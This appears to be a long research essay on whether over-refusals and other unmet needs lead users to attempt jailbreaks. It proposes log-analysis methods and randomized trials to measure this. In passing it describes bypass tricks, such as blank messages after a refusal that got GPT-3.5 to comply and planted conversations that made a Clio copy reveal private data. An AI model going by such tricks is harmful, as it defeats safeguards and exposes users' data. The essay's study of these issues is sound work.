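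A few children complied. One did not take a face check because she didn't know whether her parents would let her. Another thought that she wouldn't look old enough and that the rules were there for a reason. A third said a ban covering everyone would be easier to accept because nobody would be left out. Their comments fit research on reactance, which suggests that people resist a limit less when it seems legitimate and certain.

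The researchers also asked the children how they would change the rules. The children suggested turning off particular features, such as Snapchat's map, instead of banning the whole app. One suggested giving access by school year so that classmates would get it together. Such limited access resembles a safe partial answer from an assistant, and it might have satisfied some of the children who lied.

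People in Iran have much less choice, because American sanctions and Apple's own rules prevent them from officially opening the Apple account needed to download iPhone apps. Unofficial app stores supply these apps instead. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) studied three of these stores over five and a half months and analysed 1,767 apps. About 29% were missing from Apple's store, including banking and navigation apps that Iranians need in daily life.

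Apple often finds and revokes the developer accounts that these stores misuse, and customers lose their apps. The stores then buy new accounts and tell customers to download everything again. Enforcement makes the stores' service worse but doesn't end it, because many customers have no permitted alternative.

The stores also distribute 308 paid apps for free without permission. A customer who joined for a banking app can take a pirated game as well. Even the motive for taking a paid app is unclear, because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal are unavailable in Iran and some people may have been willing to pay but had no easy way to.

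These cases show that demand can persist despite a restriction, but neither study measured the effect of better supply. Nobody tested how many of the Australian children would stop lying about their age if they were offered limited accounts. Apple has not opened its store to Iranians, so nobody knows how many would stop using the unofficial stores.

### Which refused requests resemble piracy

NBC and its viewers both wanted the viewers to watch its programmes, but they disagreed about price and convenience. The comparison with piracy works best when an AI assistant's operator would also be happy for the user to have what they asked for.

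Over-refusal is the closest match to piracy. The hardware shop has good reason to tell its customer which cleaning products to keep apart. Better supply might work even better for her than it did for television viewers, because iTunes had to compete with free copies, while a correct answer from the assistant is free and takes less effort than pretending to work for the safety team.

Explicit fiction for adults is also fairly similar, at least where it is legal. When OpenAI shelved its adult mode, it withheld something it could have supplied and some customers wanted. A 14-year-old who asks for explicit fiction is more like the Australian children, because the operator has good reason to refuse regardless of demand.

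The man locked out of his bank account is like a viewer whose programme has moved to another shop, because he can get help from the bank's staff that its assistant can't provide. If the staff are off duty or take an hour to answer, he is in the same position as NBC's viewers in December 2007.

A film company can offer pirates a legal version of what they want, but there is no acceptable version of help making a weapon. The findings on enforcement also apply only partly. A film company benefits from every pirate who starts paying, so it can regard a 22% fall in piracy as a success. But if a filter stopped only 22% of the people who would otherwise have got help with a biological weapon, most of the danger would remain.

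The NBC and Hulu figures in the piracy studies also count downloads rather than attempts. Downloads are closer to successful jailbreaks, so the figures would not include any extra attempts that a restriction provoked.

People who jailbreak for fun are better compared to the "phone phreaks" whom Nansen and colleagues use as a model for the Australian children. These young people began exploring telephone networks in the 1960s and found ways to make free calls. They shared their discoveries in newsletters. Much of the appeal was working out how the system behaved, so cheaper calls would not have satisfied their curiosity. Phreaking declined in the 1980s, when telephone companies separated their control signals from the voice line, which stopped the old tricks from working. By then personal computers had arrived, and the same curiosity helped to shape computer hacking.

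## How can conversation logs show whether unmet needs cause attempts?

Danaher and colleagues could measure what happened when NBC left iTunes because they knew the date and had three other networks for comparison. An assistant's operator has more detailed data, including every request, every reply and often what the same customer did for months afterwards. But no log records what a refused customer would have done if the assistant had helped. Each method below uses other data in the log as a substitute.

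### What to record

An operator needs seven facts about each request. The example of the hardware shop's customer, who asked which cleaning products to keep apart, shows how easily an operator can get each fact wrong.

| What to record | In the hardware shop case | A mistake that would distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| The need | To store cleaning products safely | Judging it by alarming words such as "chemicals" |
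| Whether the assistant met it | No | Assuming that anyone who left was satisfied |
| The type of failure | Over-refusal | Counting a refusal that offered a good alternative as a failure |
| The next message | The question, reworded | Counting this retry as an attempt |
| Any attempt | The false claim about the safety team | Missing it because it was polite |
| The user | Her account | Treating a family that shares a computer as one person |
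| The time | When she sent each message | Losing the order of events across conversations |

Labellers should judge the need and the failure from the opening request and the reply alone. If they infer a failure from the user's later anger, failures will precede anger by definition. Reading later messages can also bias their judgement of the need. The woman mentioned her small children only after the first refusal, and she would have had no reason to mention them if the assistant had answered. A labeller who read whole conversations would therefore find more legitimate needs among people who were refused than among people who got answers.

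The hardest fact to establish is whether the assistant met the need. A critique titled *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human annotators in OpenAI's research on the subject barely agreed about the quality of interactions. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two members of Liu and colleagues' team judged only whether a message contained feedback, their kappa was 0.70. People can apparently agree that a user is complaining without agreeing on whether the conversation went well. An operator could ask a random sample of users a few days later whether they got what they needed, although some won't reply.

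### Detecting frustration

Automatic detectors of frustration need so little computing power that they can run on every message. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes one that developers found when Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its programming assistant. It searches users' messages for swearing, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, thinks the detector is meant to show whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. A fixed list of phrases works well for that because it doesn't change when the model does. But it would miss the hardware shop's customer, and Zeng and colleagues found that most of the swearing and insults flagged by their own word list were false alarms.

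More elaborate detectors also use behaviour. *TRACE* (2026) describes a language model that reads an agent's complete record of a task. The model looks for explicit signals, such as a thumbs-down or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as repetition or attempts to clear up a misunderstanding.

The best test of such detectors uses users' own judgements. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to pick out the messages that followed such a reply, about 18% of the total. On a scale where guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%, the best methods scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message.

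GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20% when its input also included the assistant's previous reply. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as displeasure. Some other methods improved when they compared a message with the same user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, then followed up with "SHORTER".

Detectors this weak can still help an operator decide when to offer a handover, but they can't show whether the assistant met a need. They also measure something that comes between the failure and the attempt. If refusals cause attempts by making people angry, comparing only equally angry users will hide much of the effect.

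### When an AI judge labels the logs

An AI judge has to do most of the labelling, because people can't read millions of conversations. If its mistakes are equally common after refusals and after answers, they mainly make a difference between the two groups harder to detect. Mistakes that differ between the groups are more dangerous because they can change a study's conclusion, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out.

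Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people make an attempt whether the assistant refuses or answers. After a refusal, another 80 retry in good faith, and the judge misclassifies a tenth of these retries as attempts, so it counts 28 attempts per 1,000. If almost nobody needs to retry after an answer, it counts about 20 there. Refusals will then seem to raise attempts by 40%, even though they have no effect. A toxicity score would have the same problem, because angry complaints are much more common after refusals and would count as attempts.

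Hiding the assistant's replies from the judge might help. The judge would still see the user's earlier messages, which it needs to recognise a retry. But some retries, such as "I'm not asking for anything dangerous", would reveal that the assistant had refused.

People can also check a random sample of the judge's labels and use the results to correct the total. Say the judge flags 280 of 10,000 conversations, or 2.8%. In a random sample of 1,000 from the 10,000, it flagged 28, but people find 20 real attempts. The judge overcounted by 0.8 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected rate is 2.0%. The operator would make this correction separately for refusals and answers.

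Since attempts are rare, it is more efficient to check a larger share of the flagged conversations and give each one less weight. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes design-based supervised learning, which allows this. The method works however biased the judge is, as long as every conversation had a known, nonzero chance of being checked. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the dsl software package can apply such corrections to both the supposed cause (here, the refusal) and the outcome (the attempt).

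Asking the same judge three times doesn't replace human checks, because its answers aren't independent, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out. Judges can also fail on the most relevant conversations. A content filter blocked some of Kireyev's requests to the main judge, so a second model labeled those conversations.

Operators often update their filters when they release a new model. If they also use the filter to count attempts, the count can jump on release day even if users behave as they did before. Operators should run the same version of the filter on logs from before and after the release.

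### Following one person across conversations

A person who closes a chat after a refusal and tries a trick in a new one will look like two people unless the operator links the conversations. Accounts make this easy, but public logs often have only scrambled internet addresses, and some have no user identifier at all. A whole university may share one address, and a person may use different addresses at home, at work and on a phone.

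Deshmukh and colleagues dealt with this by merging addresses that had sent nearly identical story prompts. That is sensible for unusual stories but risky for jailbreak prompts, which strangers copy from the same forums. Merging everyone who pasted the same jailbreak prompt could make many people look like one user with dozens of refusals and attempts. A study of attempts should therefore link conversations by account and exclude known jailbreak prompts from any text matching.

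Blank messages need to be labeled separately as retries, along with presses of the button that generates a new reply. In a spot check of GPT-3.5 conversations, Kireyev found that sending a blank message after a refusal often made the model produce what it had just refused. An operator that discards blank messages will wrongly conclude that these users gave up. Counting the messages as attempts would treat users as deceptive when they had only pressed a key.

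### How RAW makes use of chance

Kireyev's method, RAW, estimates whether a refusal makes people less likely to write again, and it can be adapted to study attempts. It relies on the randomness in a model's replies. If two people send the same prompt and only chance determines which of them gets an answer, the log contains something close to an experiment.

Let T be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered, and let Y be 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not. Y(1) is what a user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. RAW estimates

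τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where E means the average and the part after the bar limits it to conversations that the model refused. In words, τ is how much the refusals changed the behaviour of the people who received them. A τ of −0.10 would mean that ten in every hundred of them stopped writing because of the refusal.

RAW first uses an AI judge to label each opening reply as a refusal or not. Another model turns each opening prompt into 1,024 numbers, which are similar for prompts with similar meanings, and a moderation tool scores the prompt for risk. RAW then pairs each refused prompt with an answered one that has nearly the same numbers and risk score. For example, ten conversations contained the same request for an episode in which one character hypnotises another, from a series based on the film *Encanto*. The assistant refused the request nine times and answered it once.

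Many refused prompts have no close match, so RAW's main estimate also uses weights. A statistical model uses the prompt to estimate e, the chance of a refusal, and each answered conversation gets the weight e / (1 − e). Prompts with a 75% chance of refusal produce about three refusals for every answer, so each of those answered conversations counts three times. An answered conversation with a 20% chance of refusal counts as a quarter of a conversation. This weighting makes the answered prompts, as a group, resemble the refused ones.

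A second statistical model estimates m, the chance that the user would write again after an answer. With n refused conversations, the estimate of τ is

(1/n) × [sum over refusals of (Y − m) − sum over answers of e/(1 − e) × (Y − m)]

The first sum compares what people did after refusals with what the model predicts they would have done after answers. For example, one person left after the assistant refused their *Encanto* request. The model predicted a 29% chance that they would have continued after an answer, so they add −0.29 to the sum. The second sum corrects the predictions by testing them on people who did get answers. With enough data, the estimate is right if either e or m is right.

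The margin of error has to account for people who appear many times, because someone who sends the same prompt 500 times provides much less information than 500 people. RAW therefore groups conversations by user before calculating the margin. For one GPT-3.5 sample, this made the margin 6.55 times as wide, equivalent to shrinking the sample to about one forty-third of its size.

Finally, Kireyev tests how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. For example, users who are likely to leave might more often use a phrase that makes the model more likely to refuse but isn't captured by the 1,024 numbers. Kireyev calculates Γ, the smallest factor by which such a cause would have to multiply the odds of refusal within matched pairs to make the finding statistically insignificant. By convention, a Γ of 3 or more is strong, and six of the 13 main comparisons reached that level.

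The method fails where refusals are predictable. Llama 2, an older open model, refused 68% of the risky prompts it received, and nearly half of them had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%. That left too few similar answers for a precise comparison. For the same reason, RAW is of little use for studying requests that every model refuses, such as plain requests for a weapon. This limitation matters less for unmet needs, because the mistaken refusals that cause them often involve borderline questions, where the model's decision is more likely to vary.

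Many current assistants remember earlier conversations or follow a user's standing instructions, so two people who type the same prompt may not be giving the model the same input. A user who has told the assistant to ignore its rules, for example, may be refused more often and also make more attempts. The operator would have to match people on these memories and instructions too.

### Counting later attempts

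To study attempts, an operator can redefine Y to equal 1 if the user makes a jailbreak attempt anywhere on the service within, say, seven days. The analysis should include only legitimate requests, leave out conversations that open with an attempt, and keep everyone who left. In this invented example, each pair is two people who sent the same harmless prompt.

| Pairs | After a refusal | After an answer |
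|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Left | Asked a follow-up question |
| 5 | Reworded the request | Left |
| 6 and 7 | Left, then made an attempt in a new chat | Left |
| 8 | Made an attempt at once | Made an attempt at once |
| 9 | Left | Left, then made an attempt in a new chat |
| 10 | Left | Left |

The result depends on who counts and where:

| What the operator counts | After a refusal | After an answer |
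|---|---|---|
| Attempts among people who wrote again in the same chat | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Attempts in the same chat, among everyone | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Attempts in any chat, among everyone | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

In the first count, refusals appear to more than double the rate of attempts, but mostly because four people who had ordinary follow-up questions never asked them. The second count shows no effect because it misses the new chats. Only the third estimates τ, which is 10 percentage points here. A real study would need far more people. By a standard calculation, it would take about 2,200 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 1.2% to 2.3%, which are roughly the rates of immediate attempts in the public logs.

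The two prompts in each matched pair must also come from different people. In Kireyev's three largest WildChat samples, both prompts came from the same address in about four-fifths of matched pairs. Suppose someone is refused at noon, gets an answer to the same prompt five minutes later and makes an attempt at one o'clock. The attempt would count after both the refusal and the answer, so the pair would show no difference even if the refusal caused it.

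Even with different people, τ measures the effect of one refusal, not of a need that stays unmet. Some people will retry and get their answer within minutes. An operator can't fix this by studying only people who never got an answer, because persistent people are more likely to get one.

An estimate of τ also helps to test the share claim, that unmet needs cause a large share of all attempts. If 10,000 customers were mistakenly refused in a month and τ was 1 percentage point, the refusals led about 100 of them to make an attempt. If 1,000 customers made attempts that month, mistaken refusals account for a tenth of those customers. The operator would have to repeat this estimate for other failures. RAW can in principle handle any feature of a reply that varies by chance, so it could compare people who got a wrong answer with people who got a right one.

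### Timing, repeat users and outages

The time between a failure and a person's first attempt gives a clue to motive. Suppose 1,000 people meet a refusal, and 12 of them make their first attempt within ten minutes and five more later in the week. Among 1,000 people who got an answer to a similar request, four make their first attempt within ten minutes and five more later in the week. The eight extra attempts after refusals all come within ten minutes, as we would expect if people were still pursuing the same task. If they came weeks later, a learned habit would be more likely.

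Conversation logs need to compare users who were refused with users who got answers. An attempt that follows a refusal is only weak evidence that the refusal caused it, since some users would have made the attempt anyway. Refusals can also appear to prevent attempts if they drive users to a rival service, because those users no longer appear in the logs.

An operator can instead compare people with themselves. For each person who made an attempt, it checks whether the assistant failed them in the hour before, and whether it failed them in another hour when they were active but made no attempt. If 50 people had a failure only before the attempt and 20 had one only in the comparison hour, the odds of an attempt would be 2.5 times as high after a failure. Permanent differences between people, such as skill or a taste for mischief, can't explain the higher odds.

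In a comparison of the same user's conversations on different days, changes of mood can make refusals and attempts rise together even if refusals don't cause the attempts. A man who spends an evening trying to make the assistant say something outrageous will meet more refusals and make more attempts than on a day when he wants recipes. The comparison also leaves out people who open every conversation with a trick, without any earlier failure, so it can't estimate the share of attempts that failures cause.

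Outages avoid the problem of mood because users don't cause them. Suppose a delivery company's assistant loses its connection to the parcel-tracking system for six hours. Attempts by customers asking about parcels rise from 4 to 7 per 1,000 conversations, while attempts by customers asking about returns, which still work, rise from 4 to 5. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 2 per 1,000. This assumes that the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the operator can partly check against earlier weeks.

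An outage of this kind leaves users without help but doesn't involve a refusal, so it may produce insults rather than attempts. A faulty filter update that blocked harmless questions about one subject for a day would be a better test of refusals.

Model updates are harder to interpret, because a new model may refuse less, know more and be harder to trick all at once. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* made a before-and-after comparison but had no group of users who kept the old models. A comparison group is needed even when a model stays the same. In one of Kireyev's samples, a fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8% of prompts in November 2023 and 25% in March 2024, apparently because people were asking for different things.

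These designs describe only the people in the log, and public logs over-represent enthusiasts. *How people use ChatGPT* (not the similarly titled critique mentioned earlier) found that WildChat overstated the share of programming by a factor of four to seven compared with a broader sample. Operators have logs of their own customers, but outsiders can rarely see those logs.

### Publishing results without the conversations

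Anthropic has built a tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, that lets researchers study its conversation logs without reading them. Researchers write questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it groups similar answers, drops groups with too few people or conversations, and has Claude describe the remaining groups.

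Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside groups studied samples of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Early results from the University of Oxford are relevant to unmet needs because they link Claude refusing or disagreeing to people pushing back. The link doesn't show which came first, and pushing back includes honest retries and plain disagreement.

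A question's wording can create a false result. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if a question asks for one. The question "How did the assistant fail this user?" therefore needs an "it didn't" option. Anthropic also recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, because the boundaries between groups of open answers are partly arbitrary. The original tests of the tool did not validate Claude's judgements of users' emotions.

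The outside groups couldn't read the conversations to check for such mistakes, so they tried their questions on WildChat first. Some questions worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and creative.

Anthropic Insights doesn't yet support research that follows people over time, so it would miss an attempt in a new chat the next day. Anthropic could link conversations from the same account on its own servers and mark each one yes or no for whether that account made an attempt within a week. Researchers would then see only the totals.

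Researchers disagree about whether the tool's written descriptions are private enough. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations that resembled an invented patient's. The planted text led the tool to reveal the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice, partly because it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that as more outside researchers get access, more people will know a study's design in advance.

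*Urania* (2025) proposes summaries with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Random changes to the results make any given result almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. The guarantee usually reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in written summaries.

To help show whether unmet needs cause attempts, a provider could publish how many people were refused or got an answer, and how many in each group later made an attempt, without any written summaries. With a common privacy setting and each person counted once, the random noise added to protect privacy would usually change a count of 230 by only one or two. Matched comparisons need more care, because removing one person can change how others are paired. A table of rates also wouldn't need descriptions of how people got round Claude's safeguards, which the pilot withheld.

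Outsiders would still have to trust the labels used to make the table. The provider could publish its instructions to the AI judge and the judge's error rates, measured separately after refusals and after answers. It could also let an independent auditor label a random sample of conversations on the provider's servers, without seeing whether the assistant had refused.

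## Which experiments could compare better help with tighter restrictions?

Researchers who study logs have to look for refusals that happened by chance, but an operator that controls its assistant can randomly assign some users better help and others tighter limits. No published trial seems to have done this and measured jailbreak attempts. Such a trial looks feasible, though, because companies have run live experiments on their assistants that come close to the size and length it would need.

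### A trial with four groups

The trial would cover harmless requests that assistants often refuse, such as the question about storing cleaning products. It would vary how readily a filter blocks these requests (restriction) and what people get when it does (help). They would get either a bare refusal (ordinary help) or a reason and as much of the answer as is safe (improved help).

The invented results below are the number of users per 1,000 who make at least one attempt within four weeks.

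| | Ordinary help | Improved help | Effect of improved help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restriction | 22 | 19 | −3 |
| Tighter restriction | 32 | 21 | −11 |
| Effect of tighter restriction | +10 | +2 | |

The main effect of help is the average of −3 and −11, or −7. The main effect of restriction is the average of +10 and +2, or +6. Tightening the restriction changes the effect of help from −3 to −11, so the interaction is −8. Better help has a larger effect under the tighter restriction because the filter stops more people, so more people see the improved reply.

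For an operator in the top left cell, though, improving help alone would lower the rate from 22 to 19, and tightening restrictions alone would raise it from 22 to 32. The main effects of −7 and +6 are averages that match neither change. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a history of medical trials with this design, quotes a warning that an interaction biases the usual estimate of what one treatment does by itself. It adds that the fault lies in a comparison that doesn't match the question, not in the design. Publishing all four rates would let each operator make the comparison it needs.

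### Adding a handover

Handover to a person could be a third factor, with three levels: no offer, an offer after the second failed reply, or an offer in the first refusal. The experiment would then have twelve groups.

In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues couldn't randomise the timing of handovers, so late ones went to customers who were already frustrated. A new trial would randomise the timing before the conversation starts and compare everyone assigned to a late offer with everyone assigned to an early one, including people who never needed either. Comparing only those who accepted an offer would bias the comparison again, because anyone who accepts a late offer has already stayed through two failures.

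The groups can also affect each other. If early offers send more people to the same staff, the queue grows for customers who get late offers, and early handover will look better than it is. Separate queues would avoid this. Under California's new law, a large company could withhold the offer from the "no offer" group but would still have to connect anyone who asked for a person.

### The laboratory version

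In a laboratory, participants could have half an hour to plan safe storage for a dozen household products, with a £5 bonus for a correct plan. The assistant would answer most of their questions but wrongly refuse one, or several under the tighter restriction.

Følstad and colleagues offer a good model for choosing the task. They drew 200 requests at random from the more than 1,700 that a banking chatbot could recognise, cut these to 60, and had 63 people rate how complex, personal and risky each request was. Similar ratings could identify tasks that people see as plainly harmless, so that a refusal comes across as a mistake. The bonus also puts real money at stake, which their experiment did not.

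After the refusal, participants should be free to do whatever they like. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes a similar setup in a programming course. Students working on three coding tasks could take limited help or press a "See Solution" button that switched the limits off. Their reasons for pressing it included time pressure and curiosity. They were doing real coursework, but pressing the button was not a jailbreak attempt because the course allowed it.

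In the storage task, participants could reword the question, check a reference sheet, ask a member of staff, give up the bonus or lie to the assistant. At least one honest option must lead to the bonus, because otherwise the experiment would only measure how many people lie when that is the only way to earn it. A false story should also work no better than an honest rewording, so that participants don't learn that lying gives them an advantage.

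The instructions can easily invite the behaviour that the trial is meant to measure. Telling people to get a forbidden reply, as Yu and colleagues did, tests their skill but doesn't show who would have tried unprompted. In this trial, the instructions would say only "Complete the plan using anything on this page". The advertisement wouldn't mention rules, limits or jailbreaks either, because advertising a jailbreak study would attract hobbyists. Questions about motives would come at the end.

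Another group should do the same task with an assistant that never refuses. If 2% of that group make an attempt, the setting alone probably produces about that many, and only the share above 2% in the other groups can be attributed to the refusal.

Experiments with imagined scenarios are much cheaper, but they don't test whether people try to get around a refusal. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants could only rate the replies they read. Nahar and colleagues also used ratings, and found that people with a stronger desire for definite answers judged refusing systems more harshly. Those people may also be quicker to try a trick, but ratings can't show that. Someone who only imagines a refusal loses nothing, so they have nothing to gain by lying. If asked whether they would lie, many would presumably say no because it's the respectable answer.

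Participants would know from the start that the assistant could make mistakes and that the researchers were recording their messages. Afterwards the researchers would explain that they had planned the refusal, pay everyone the bonus, and let anyone withdraw their data. They should also tell people who lied to the assistant that lying was one of the behaviors under study, so that those people don't leave feeling caught out.

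A laboratory trial can detect only large differences. If 10% of people make an attempt with ordinary help and 5% do with improved help, the trial needs about 430 people in each group to detect the difference. Detecting the smaller differences likely among real users requires a field trial.

### The field version

The field version would run on a deployed assistant for several weeks. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) is a good precedent. The researchers tested two versions of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. About 6,700 people used each version over three weeks, and the share who came back within seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new version. Complaints about the assistant stayed at just under 0.8% of the exchanges the researchers analysed,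 which shows that a live trial can track behaviour even rarer than jailbreak attempts seem to be after refusals.

Each user should be randomly assigned to one version for the whole trial. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 live experiments that Khan Academy ran in five months on its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Most of them assigned each conversation separately, so the same student could get different versions. This gives more data for the same number of students, and it works for measuring how fast the tutor replies. In a trial of jailbreak attempts, it would make the groups harder to compare, because someone who learned a trick under the tight restriction could use it later under the ordinary one.

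Khanmigo also provides the closest thing to a published test of tighter limits. It is not supposed to reveal the final answer to an exercise, but some students try to coax it out. After one change to its internal instructions, Khanmigo gave away answers 85.5% less often. However, the share of students' messages that showed active thinking fell by 18%, apparently because more students just asked for the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers told Khanmigo how well each student knew the subject. It then gave away answers 55% less often, with no significant drop in active thinking.

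The first change limited what students could get and the second was closer to better help, so the comparison favours better help. But asking for an answer isn't a jailbreak attempt, and Udeshi and colleagues inferred the rise in asking for answers from observation. They also tested the two changes separately, so the results can't show how the changes would work together.

The Khan Academy experiments usually lasted one or two weeks, which is too short for this question. After each improvement, students soon found new ways to coax out answers, and some of the gains disappeared. A one-week trial would therefore make restrictions look better than they are. Experiments should also test all the groups at the same time. Khanmigo's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who used it during the holidays were more motivated.

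A field trial must define which users it will compare before it starts. The tighter filter refuses more people, many of whom have milder questions than those the looser filter refuses. If the operator compared only refused users, the two groups would contain different mixes of people, and attempts to get around the filter could fall per refusal even if the tighter restriction had provoked more of them. The operator should instead enrol people when they first ask about any subject on a fixed list of harmless subjects, then count everything they do from then on, whether or not the assistant refused.

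Every group keeps at least today's limits on harmful requests. The operator treats doubtful requests as harmful, so it would not loosen limits on the bereaved daughter's question about her father's email account.

### What counts as success

An experiment comparing better help with tighter restrictions would need to measure attempts per user, successful harmful outputs, tasks completed and users lost. An operator that measured only attempts per user could lower that number by driving people away.

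Suppose the tighter restriction cuts the number of people who make an attempt from 27 to 20 per 1,000, while the number who stop using the assistant rises from 100 to 200. If the extra 100 would have made attempts at the old rate, their departure accounts for about three of the seven fewer people making attempts. It accounts for more if the people who left were the most inclined to push back.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reported how many people dropped out of each group, as any trial should. Of 183 participants, 28 left before the 21 days ended, 43% of them from the group using the chatbot. The main analysis covered only the 155 who finished, as the researchers had planned. In a trial of restrictions, the same rule would exclude people who dropped out because of the restrictions.

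Keeping users isn't proof of good help either, because an assistant can keep people by flattering them. When Zhu and colleagues tested different training goals on simulated users, choosing replies only to win agreement produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that their chosen mix of goals did.

Counting completed tasks can also mislead. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse on their own. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students with unrestricted access may have finished more homework, but they needed to learn the subject.

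Harmful outputs are so rare that the trial can't rule out an increase. Even if none occurred among 7,000 users, the true rate could be as high as one in about 2,300. Specialist testers should therefore check each version before the public uses it.

### How many people it would take

In the public logs, 2.3% of refusals led to an immediate jailbreak-style message. If the blank messages had contained attempts as often as the others did, the figure would have been 2.7%. A trial that follows people for weeks will also catch later attempts, so 2.7% is a reasonable figure to plan with. Suppose better help would cut it to 2.0%. The number of people needed in each group is

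n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.027 and p₂ is 0.020. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The answer is about 7,340 per group, or 14,700 in total.

The two-by-two design can test both main questions with the same 14,700 people. Half get improved help and half don't. Half of each group gets the tighter restriction, so each cell has about 3,670 people.

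Detecting the interaction requires a much larger sample than detecting a main effect. The interaction is the gap between two differences, each estimated from only half the people and so with twice the variance of a main effect. Subtracting one difference from the other doubles the variance again. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore requires four times the total sample, about 59,000 people. An interaction half that size requires sixteen times the sample, about 235,000 people.

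| What the trial must detect | Total number of people |
|---|---|
| Main effect of help, from 2.7% to 2.0% | 14,700 |
| Effect of early handover compared with none, if equally large | 22,000 |
| Interaction as large as the main effect | 59,000 |
| Interaction half as large | 235,000 |

Testing several effects at once requires more observations. In an example in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025), detecting two main effects and their interaction took 720 observations when each test had its own 5% limit on false alarms, and 1,056 when the limit covered all three tests together.

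The figures above also assume that the assistant refuses everyone in the trial. If it refuses only half of them, and 1.2% of the rest make an attempt regardless of the quality of help, the overall rate falls from 1.95% to 1.6%. Each group then needs about 22,300 people instead of 7,340.

Repeat users are another reason to count people instead of conversations. When Kireyev allowed for them in the WildChat samples, the margins of error grew by about a fifth in the mildest cases and about fivefold in the largest sample. A trial that counted conversations would need about 10,600 per group if its margins grew by a fifth, and roughly 25 times the original number if they grew fivefold. Kireyev's margins were for whether people wrote again, and attempts may be even more concentrated in a few users. Ash's users averaged more than eight sessions each, so Zhu and colleagues analysed one session per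 user.

Their trial, with about 13,400 users, was nearly large enough to detect the main effect of help. But here every participant has to send one of the listed requests. If 5% of an assistant's users send one during the trial, the operator needs about 294,000 users for the main effect and nearly 1.2 million for the interaction. A large provider could run a trial that size, but the hardware shop could not.

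### Consent and distressed users

Companies constantly test changes on their users, usually with only the permission their terms of service give them. Ash's users had opted in to research on their anonymised data, but the company assigned them to versions under its terms of service. An ethics board exempted the analysis from full review because it used existing records. That exemption covers the researchers' later use of the data, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have asked users before changing how its mental health chatbot talked to them.

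Terms of service probably provide enough consent for a trial of kinder refusals. A trial of tighter restrictions is harder to justify, because the operator would be withholding harmless answers from users to see how they react. One solution is to run the trial only when the operator already plans to tighten its limits, and to choose at random who gets them first. Alibaba did something similar when it tested an AI system with some of its workers and gave it to the rest the day after the experiment ended. An operator with no such plans should ask for volunteers, though they may behave better than usual because they know they are in a study.

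Distressed users shouldn't be in the tight group or the group without a handover offer. Every version needs the same response to a crisis, and the restrictions should end at once for anyone who becomes distressed, though that person should still be counted in the results. Zhu and colleagues would have stopped their experiment if distress or complaints had risen. They also chose not to try some versions on real people because simulated users had brooded or revealed less in response. Simulations can help rule out bad versions, but they can't replace the trial, because simulated and real results pointed in the same direction in only 65% of 43 earlier comparisons on Ash.

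### Who could run it

Kireyev argues that experiments on refusals are hard to run because they usually require answering risky requests that the assistant would otherwise decline. Using only harmless requests avoids most of this problem. A business that uses a model through a provider's fixed interface can't loosen the model's own refusals, but it can add its own filter, write better replies to the requests that filter blocks, and offer a handover. With enough customers, it could run the whole design on that filter. University researchers could run the laboratory version with an open model, but would need a company's cooperation for the field version.

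A company that sells the assistant has an interest in the result, so it should publish its plan before the trial starts. The plan would specify the list of harmless subjects, the definition of an attempt, the length of follow-up, the main comparison and the rule for stopping early. It would also commit the company to publishing whatever it finds. Udeshi and colleagues describe only some of their 40 or more experiments, mainly those that changed their measures. If none of 40 changes had any effect, chance alone would still produce about two significant results, on average, on any one measure.
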